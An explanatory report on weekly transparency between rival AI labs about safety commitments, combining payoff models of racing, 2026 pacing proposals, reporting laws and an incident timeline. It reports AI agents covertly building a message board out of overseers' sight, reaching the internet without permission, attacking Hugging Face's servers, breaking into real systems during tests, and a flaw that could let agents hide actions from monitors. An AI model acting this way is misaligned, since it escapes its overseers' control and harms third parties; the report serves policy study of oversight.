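# Week-by-week transparency between competing AI labs about their safety commitments

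## What problem is week-by-week transparency meant to solve?

Week-by-week transparency is the idea that competing AI labs would show one another, every week or so, whether they are keeping their safety commitments. It concerns frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. A safety commitment is a lab's stated promise to do, limit or refrain from something to reduce risk, such as testing a model before release or holding back a training run. No such weekly arrangement appears to exist. Interest in one comes from several heads of labs, who said publicly in 2026 that they would like the whole field to move more carefully but fear what would happen to a lab that did so alone.

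A lab that spends two extra months on testing and security work releases its model two months later, and a rival that skips the work can take the customers and revenue that pay for the next model. But if a badly controlled model causes a catastrophe, the careful lab suffers along with the careless one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) framed the choice as one between slowing down, and perhaps falling behind, and pressing ahead, and perhaps losing control of what the lab builds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls this kind of situation a collective action problem. Everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it would do better by defecting, which here means breaking a shared commitment while others keep it.

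### Two labs and one payoff table

Suppose two evenly matched labs, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **Lab A races** | *x*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab gets 4 if both slow, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows alone. A lab that races while the other slows gets *x*. If *x* is 5, the table is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing if B slows (5 against 4) and also if B races (2 against 0), so it races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed.

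If *x* is 3, the table describes an assurance problem. A does better to slow if B slows (4 against 3), but still does better to race if B races. A's choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B slowing. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and *xp* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so A slows when *p* exceeds 2/(6 − *x*), which here is two thirds. If A puts *p* at one half, it will race, for an expected 2.5 against 2. If a credible report raises *p* to nine in ten, A will slow, for an expected 3.6 against 2.9.

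The threshold rises as a solitary lead becomes more valuable. It is 80% when *x* is 3.5 and 100% when *x* is 4. Above 4, knowing what B is doing this week is not enough by itself to make A slow. Reports can still help in a prisoner's dilemma because the labs face each other again next week, and a lab that learns of a defection can respond to it. How much the reports help depends heavily on how soon the lab learns.

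Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives a more conditional account. In its model, two firms develop a technology, and each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Further progress also adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's choice depends on how fast further development would raise its profits compared with how fast it exposes the firm to disaster. When the profit rate is well ahead, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the danger is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too, which is the assurance problem.

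*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can slow down and speed up again at will. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. When disaster risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high risk, only restraint is an equilibrium. When one firm is ahead, restraint in equilibrium means that the leader waits while the follower runs at full speed to catch up, so a report that a trailing lab is racing would not be a sign of defection.

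In both models, the firms know how dangerous each level of technology is. Real labs disagree about this, and a lab that thinks the danger is small may in effect act as if *x* were 5 while a rival acts as if it were 3. Reports about the labs' conduct would do little to settle that disagreement.

Statements from the labs suggest that they face an assurance problem. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In June his colleagues Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for coordination that would let labs verify that rivals had stopped or slowed, so that no bad actor could "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia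 Inquirer, 2026).

Such statements are weak evidence, however, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say it would stop if others did, and it risks nothing by offering while nobody can take it up. Past conduct is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months, and none did. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that no lab could be confident the others would follow. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that a pause made little sense to him at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra months. If other heads of labs thought the same, even perfect knowledge of their rivals would not have led them to pause in 2023.

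### Three kinds of commitment

The evidence a rival needs depends on the commitment. Some commitments are to do something, such as run a set of tests before release or monitor AI agents inside the company. The evidence for these is a record of the action, such as a test log or an outside tester's findings. A single genuine record can show whether a test took place, but not whether the test was any good.

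Other commitments are promises to stay below a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run or on a model's measured capability. The evidence for these is a quantity, and the report has to cover all relevant activity. Fifty accurate entries in a ledger of computing power prove little if a fifty-first is missing. One proposal of this type is Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure (VCAD), in which a lab would regularly report how it divides its computing power among uses and an independent auditor would check the report.

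Promises not to do something are the hardest to show to have been kept. For example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reproduces. To confirm such a delay from outside, a rival would need reason to believe that the lab had no training run covered by the delay under way anywhere, including on rented machines.

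A single rule can require more than one kind of check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a rule requiring every developer to follow a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. Inspectors could verify that a given project follows its approved case, by reading the code if necessary. They would also have to ensure that no development was going on outside a safety case, which the report treats as a separate problem.

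*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to monitor a lab without monitoring its chips: mandatory capability reports, outside evaluations, inspections, auditors inside the company, automated auditors, espionage by governments and protected channels for whistleblowers. These suit different promises. A capability report helps check a promise to stay within a capability limit, and an inside auditor can confirm that a lab ran its tests. Whistleblowers matter most when a lab has promised not to do something, because an employee may know of a project that is missing from every report.

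### The six parts of a mechanism

Any arrangement of this sort needs a checkable claim, a measurement, a check on the measurement, a way to report to rivals, a reporting interval and a response. Suppose Lab A promises Lab B that it will not begin pretraining its next model until an outside evaluator confirms that it has closed two named gaps in its security, and Lab B makes the same promise in return.

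The claim must be one that evidence could prove false. "Begin pretraining" is too loose, since Lab A could call an early run an experiment. The labs therefore agree that the promise covers any training job that uses more than 5,000 AI chips for more than 48 hours. Real commitments are rarely this specific. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that discussing verification is premature, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This objection is strongest for promises that a model is safe. A promise about the size and date of a training run is easier to state precisely, though it gives a rival less information about danger.

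Lab A measures its jobs with scheduling software, which records the chips and hours each one uses, and then lists the jobs above the threshold. An embedded evaluator, an independent outsider who works inside the lab with access like an employee's, checks this list against the electricity and billing records of every data centre the lab owns or rents. Clark (2026), discussing *Racing to Ruin* in *Import AI 468*, insists that a slowdown would need ways for companies to share information about their development as well as tools to verify it.

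The evaluator can tell Lab B only that there was no such job, that there was one, or that she could not tell, so Lab B learns nothing about the model's design.

The reporting interval, the time between one report and the next, also affects the detection lag, which is the time from the start of a defection until rivals learn of it. Suppose each report covers a week ending on Sunday and the evaluator needs until Wednesday to finish it. If Lab A secretly starts a run on a Tuesday and the evaluator catches it, Lab B learns of it eight days later. With quarterly reports and the same three days of checking, a run that began on the first day of the quarter would stay hidden for about 94 days, and it might be over by then.

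The response is what Lab B does with the answer. The labs might agree that an answer of "could not tell" leads to a second inspection within three days, and that a confirmed run releases Lab B from its promise. They would also have to plan for false alarms, where a report makes a compliant lab look as if it had defected. A long hardware test could look like a training run on the electricity meter, and if release were automatic, one misread test would end the agreement.

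### How the question became practical in 2026

The 2026 proposals include some of these parts but not others. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wrote, "The world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

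The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. They disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The long list of names is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular scheme.

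Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that companies have time to align and safeguard their models and outsiders can confirm they have. Two things had persuaded him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The other was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

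He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic took on this step alone, and Amodei considers it the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Next, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

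Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He added that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* records that Elon Musk joined the call on the day the essay appeared. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution was more reserved. She argued that independent audits remain voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish their commitments. In terms of the invented case, the labs had agreed on who might check the claim before they had agreed on the claim itself.

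Two essays dated 30 November went further. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and the government could block models that failed independent tests, as Common Dreams reports.

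In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits, which could loosen over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also want labs to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive capability threshold. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, they do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen after a breach. Amodei would rely largely on the law for both.

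Altman and Brockman also described the assurance problem, writing that OpenAI makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Their example was the company's pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models at what they called a real competitive cost. The pause suggests that a lab may stop briefly without knowing whether its rivals will do the same, even if it loses ground to them, at least after a scare like the one in July. It is much more doubtful that a lab would do so for a year.

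### Has anyone asked for weekly reports?

No published proposal of 2025 or 2026 appears to ask for weekly reports between labs. The usual words are "regular", as in VCAD, and "ongoing", as in Amodei's "ongoing, employee-like access" for evaluators. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* comes closest to continuous visibility. It describes inspectors inside the labs who would observe operations through the companies' existing monitoring systems. They would see as much as a company's head of information security but could not operate anything. But the proposal concerns a treaty between governments, and the inspectors would come from competing nations, chiefly the United States and China.

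The case for a short reporting interval is that AI development moves quickly. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented on the July statement that at the current pace new models would arrive every couple of weeks and significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. If he is right, a quarterly report would describe models that five or six newer ones had already overtaken. An embedded evaluator might notice a broken promise the day it happened, but Amodei's three steps set no deadline for telling rival labs.

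## What do rival labs learn about one another today, and how late?

Frontier labs do not appear to report to one another on any schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic learn about each other's safety work mostly as the public does, from what the other lab publishes and from what journalists, outside testers and hacked companies reveal. Governments also receive some reports that rivals never see. In 2026, some news reached rivals after ten days and some after more than a year.

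### What labs publish, and what gets out anyway

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes what the model can do, which tests the lab ran and what risks it found. A rival can learn a lot from the card, but only once the model is ready for release. A model that stays inside the company may never get a card. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

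A card also contains only what the lab knew on the day of release. After Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused staff access to the model.

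Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The second report, 186 pages long, came out on 14 August and covers February to 15 July, so the events in it were between one and about six months old. It revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Until then, a rival could easily have misjudged how far ahead Anthropic was.

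The same report disclosed a failed safeguard. Anthropic runs automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with this protection, until April 2026, the filters did not run on a stream of contractors' chats, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Rivals would want to hear about such a failure quickly, but Anthropic could not have told them while it believed the filters were on.

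Labs learn some news about their rivals from third parties and from executives' remarks. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. By 30 July, according to Axios, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. The company described the pause in a formal post 19 days later.

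Labs also learn about one another from job candidates. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This may well spread good habits, but no lab would use it to report a broken promise.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

Two American states and the European Union have set deadlines for reporting to the authorities. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act takes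 effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The periods below come from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| | Deadline for serious incidents | Other reports to government |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets |
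| **New York** | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same summaries, every three months or on another schedule that the state accepts |
| **EU code** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | A report on each model's risks and safeguards before it goes on the market |

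Rivals receive none of these reports. Both states exempt the incident reports and the summaries from their public records laws. Each state will publish a yearly report on incidents, with anonymised and combined details, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. There are so few large labs that a rival might guess which one an entry concerned, but the incident could have happened a year earlier.

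Both states also define a critical safety incident narrowly. It includes death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on the deception clause. Secretly starting a training run that a lab had promised to postpone would not count as an incident.

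The public duties are more useful to a rival. In both states a large developer must publish its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. A rival would learn within a month that a lab had weakened its written commitments, but not whether the lab had kept the old ones. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Neither state requires this summary for a model that the lab uses only internally.

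Lying in these documents carries some risk. Both laws forbid a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but a rival that suspects a breach cannot sue under that state's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's regulator may consider further requirements to report or publish safety information. The state could therefore ask for more frequent public reports without passing a new law.

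### How long the news took in 2026

The delay before rivals learn of an incident includes the time a lab takes to notice it and the time it then takes to disclose it. According to OpenAI's account of the July attack, its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A security alert reached OpenAI's staff on 19 July, and they made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the first commands. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

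The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a software store on OpenAI's internal network. The agents then began using the store as a message board, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They had the store rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

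This makes it hard to say when a company "knows" something. New York's 72-hour period can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Lawyers could disagree over whether one team's observations in May would have met that standard.

Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. Its earliest case of a model breaking into real systems during a test dates from April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, summarising the company's answers to him. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The office adds that nothing in those answers suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. That is a critic's inference, but the timing suggests that OpenAI's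 announcement prompted Anthropic's review. If so, an earlier announcement might have led Anthropic to find its own incidents sooner.

A lab knows when it has decided to pause, so the whole delay before rivals find out is the time it takes to tell them. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It gave its formal account of the summer's pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks, which it revealed at the end of August, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

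OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed it on 1 October. The company announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run became public on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the run was originally due to start in November.

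| What happened | Began | Time to notice | Made public | Time to tell | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days | 21 July | 1 day | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into real systems during tests | April | About 3 months | 30 July | A week at most | Office of Rep. Casar; Anthropic |
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters miss contractors' chats | May 2025 | Probably about 11 months | 14 August | Probably about 4 months | The Next Web |
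| OpenAI pauses some training | About 20 July | None | By 30 July, in Altman's remarks; 18 August, in a formal post | About 10 days; about 29 days | Help Net Security; Axios; OpenAI |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Before 31 August | None | 31 August | Probably several weeks | Nolan; Anthropic |
| OpenAI restarts training after its September pause | 1 October | None | 23 October | 22 days | The Straits Times |
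| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | November (original start) | None | 30 November | Under a month after the original start | Mathur |

The figures for the filters assume that Anthropic noticed the gap when it ended, in April 2026. The date for OpenAI's summer pause is approximate, because the two-week halt in training may have begun some days after the shutdown on 20 July. The table leaves out anything a lab has never noticed or never disclosed, so typical lags may be longer than the table shows.

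The longest delays arose because labs had not noticed the problems themselves, so more frequent reports alone would have done little to shorten them. Anthropic, for example, could have reported every week, in good faith, that its filters were running. Better monitoring would help more. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

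A lab knows at once when it pauses or restarts training. With a weekly report, rivals could have learned that OpenAI was training again within days instead of after three weeks.

### Could a rival have confirmed the slowdowns?

Suppose that in July Anthropic had promised to slow down for as long as OpenAI did. On 18 August it would have read about OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts. The pause had already ended, and it had applied only to the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI later wrote that it "did not halt all research", but Anthropic would not have known which other projects had continued or how large they were.

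OpenAI also wrote on 18 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training. A rival could still act on this news. But the post did not give the run's size or planned start date, and it named no outsider who had checked the claim. OpenAI said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. A rival could see whether OpenAI released a new model that fortnight, but labs often go two weeks without a release, so this would have told it very little about whether the run was on hold.

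The cost of the slowdown might have been some evidence that it was real, since a lab is less likely to fake something expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and said its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Outsiders could check little of this. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That estimate did not cover the pause, and Fortune said the total cost was unknown.

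The reason for the pause was much easier to confirm. Hugging Face had reported the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, later published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. A rival could be confident that OpenAI had good cause to stop, but it had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what had stopped and for how long.

The September pause covered more. OpenAI halted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A rival that had also stopped and was waiting for OpenAI to announce its restart would have stayed idle for another 22 days, twice as long as the pause.

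The rival also could not have confirmed that OpenAI was ready to restart. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments, and it says it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but even these reviewers had not yet verified the fixes, so a competitor had little chance of doing so.

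Anthropic's pause in August was no easier to check. The company announced it while preparing to resume testing, and an independent review by METR was still only planned, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic announced its later delay while rivals still had time to respond. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, largely from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues.

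A rival might hear about some of these staff moves from people in the industry. The delay is harder to confirm, because a rival would have to know when the run would otherwise have started. Proof that pretraining began in January would not show that Anthropic had planned to begin in November. A rival would also need a schedule written before anyone decided to postpone the run. The embedded evaluators who had begun working with Anthropic by then might be able to see one.

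Rivals would also find it hard to tell how much progress Anthropic had given up. If its researchers kept improving their training methods during the delay, the next model could start training six weeks late but be finished less than six weeks behind schedule. Moving so many engineers to safety work makes this less likely, but rivals could not see how much capabilities research had continued. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American labs. A rival that matched the delay would risk losing similar ground, largely on Anthropic's word.

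## Does seeing a rival's conduct make a lab more careful?

Quick news of a broken promise would protect a lab that had slowed down in good faith. It could also deter cheating, because a lab that expects its rivals to find out soon has less to gain from it. But knowing more about a rival can also make a lab less careful. In some models of technology races, teams that learn how close their competitors are take more risks to win. The deterrence comes from knowing whether a rival has kept its promise and the risk-taking from knowing how capable it is, and a weekly report could easily reveal both.

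### How long can a defection stay hidden?

Game theorists study promises of this sort as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to earlier moves. Suppose a lab earns *c* a week while every lab keeps its promises. If it defects, it earns *d* a week until its rivals find out, then *p* a week after that, because the rivals give up their own restraint and race. (Here *p* is a payoff, not the probability in the earlier example.) A lab earns the most by defecting unseen and the least by racing openly, so *d* > *c* > *p*.

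The lab also cares less about later weeks. It values next week's earnings at *k* times this week's, where *k* is less than 1, and the following week's at *k*² times. If it cooperates forever, its earnings are worth *c* + *ck* + *ck*² + …, which sums to *c*/(1 − *k*). If it defects and the detection lag is *L* weeks, its earnings are worth [*d*(1 − *k*ᴸ) + *pk*ᴸ]/(1 − *k*). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

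*k*ᴸ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

The left side is the weight the lab gives today to earnings *L* weeks away, when the punishment would begin. The right side is the weekly gain from cheating divided by the weekly drop in earnings once the rivals find out.

Suppose *d* is 10, *c* is 6 and *p* is 2. The right side is then 4/8, or 0.5. Cooperation is still worthwhile with a lag of up to about 13.5 weeks if *k* is 0.95, or about 6.6 weeks if *k* is 0.90.

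The best time for a lab to start cheating is just after a reporting period opens. With three days of checking, as in the invented case of Labs A and B, a defection can stay hidden for up to 94 days under quarterly reports and 10 under weekly ones. At a *k* of 0.95, quarterly reports pass by less than a day, so they fail in any quarter with 92 days. At 0.90 they fail by almost seven weeks, while weekly reports pass easily. Monthly reports also pass at 0.90, with a lag of at most 34 days. They fail only at lower values of *k*, such as 0.80, where the longest tolerable lag is about three weeks.

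Frequent reports also help when each one might miss the defection. Suppose *k* is 0.90 and a weekly check has only a one in five chance of finding a secret training run. *k*ᴸ then averages about 0.61 over the possible lags, which is still above 0.5, so cheating is not worthwhile. A quarterly check that never misses gives only 0.24. But this calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the run. If the run is on rented machines that no evaluator knows about, every check will miss it.

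### Why does faster progress call for shorter lags?

Few companies discount money by 5% or 10% a week. A company that discounts by 10% a year values next week's earnings at about 0.998 times this week's. If *k* reflected only this discounting, cheating would be worthwhile only if it stayed hidden for more than six years.

However, *k* also contains the chance that the race will still be going next week. A lab has less reason to fear a punishment in ten weeks if the race may be over in five. With a chance *h* that the race ends in any given week, *k* is roughly 0.998 × (1 − *h*). Using the same payoffs as before, the longest tolerable lags are:

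| Chance that the race ends in a given week | Average time until it ends | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 weeks | 58 weeks |
| 2% | 50 weeks | 31 weeks |
| 5% | 20 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |

The deterrence argument for weekly reports depends on believing that the race could end within months. Someone who expects it to last for years could accept a report every six months.

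*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls the case for a definite finish line in the AI race speculative. AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. But the paper adds that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game that companies play only once, and companies that expect no further rounds have less reason to cooperate.

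### What if a secret lead cannot be undone?

The example assumes that a lab that cheats does badly once it is caught. But a lab that has secretly trained a better model keeps the model after its rivals find out, which raises *p*. If *p* is 5 instead of 2, the longest tolerable lag at a *k* of 0.90 falls from 6.6 weeks to about two. If *p* is 6, which is what the lab would get by cooperating, even a lag of a few days is too long. And if the lab has already won by the time its rivals find out, no later punishment can deter it.

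Rivals would then have to detect the defection before the lead became decisive. If that took three weeks, a weekly report that arrived within ten days of the defection would leave them at least eleven days to respond, whereas a quarterly report might arrive too late.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how large such a lead would be when two firms have agreed to develop no faster than safety research allows, and each sees the other's internal progress only after a fixed lag. If one firm secretly develops at full speed, it builds a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed speed. For example, if the agreed speed is 60% of full speed, a 94-day lag gives the cheating firm a lead worth about 38 days of full-speed work, and a ten-day lag gives it four. The rival can switch to full speed when it finds out, but it never catches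 up because both firms are then developing at the same speed.

How much the lag matters depends on the danger. At low risk, firms race whatever the lag, because a firm gains from racing even if its rival responds at once. At high risk, restraint can last however long the lag, because neither firm wants to go faster than is safe. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the lag is short enough, as in the simple example. Fudenberg and Koh's condition on the lag takes the same form as the inequality above if the risk is the same at every level above the safe one. Even a short lag does not guarantee restraint in this range, because racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking models that a lab has not yet released.

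Faster news can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can never restart once they stop. They consider the case where each firm fears its rival may be of a type that never stops. The firms could agree to stop on the same day, but if news travels quickly, each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, since it loses little by waiting briefly. Faster news helps if one firm instead stops first and hopes the other follows, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

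In one numerical example, the unit of time is the average wait until disaster if the race continues. When each firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at about 8%, both can agree to stop on the same day if news takes more than 2.3 units to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only below 0.56 units. The range in which they always race disappears once each firm puts the chance above about 12%. The exact figures depend on invented profits and risks, but they suggest that labs would need a little trust in one another before faster reports could help.

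### What else makes cooperation likelier?

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage from cheating, and heavy shared losses if everyone cheats.

Three of these appear directly in the inequality. With *k* at 0.90, raising the shared gain *c* from 6 to 8 extends the longest tolerable lag from 6.6 weeks to 13.2. Cutting the cheat's earnings *d* from 10 to 8 instead extends it to 10.4 weeks, and cutting the value of open racing from 2 to 0 extends it to 8.7. Labs that cannot manage weekly reports might get a similar benefit by changing the payoffs, for example by sharing the results of expensive safety research with labs that keep their promises.

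The law could also make cheating less profitable. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, legal liability and market pressure already make companies in older industries pay for unsafe products. AI companies face much weaker pressure. New York's maximum fine for a false statement about a lab's safety framework is $3 million, less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company the rule covers.

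The inequality covers only the temptation to cheat. It leaves out the losses of a lab that cooperates while its rival cheats, which may decide whether a lab joins an agreement at all. Suppose an honest lab earns nothing while a rival secretly races, instead of the 6 a week it would earn if both cooperated. Ignoring discounting, it loses about 9 in the ten days before a weekly report exposes the rival, and about 81 in the 94 days before a quarterly one does. A lab that could lose 81 needs to trust its rival much more before agreeing to slow down than a lab that could lose 9.

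### Can too much information make a race more dangerous?

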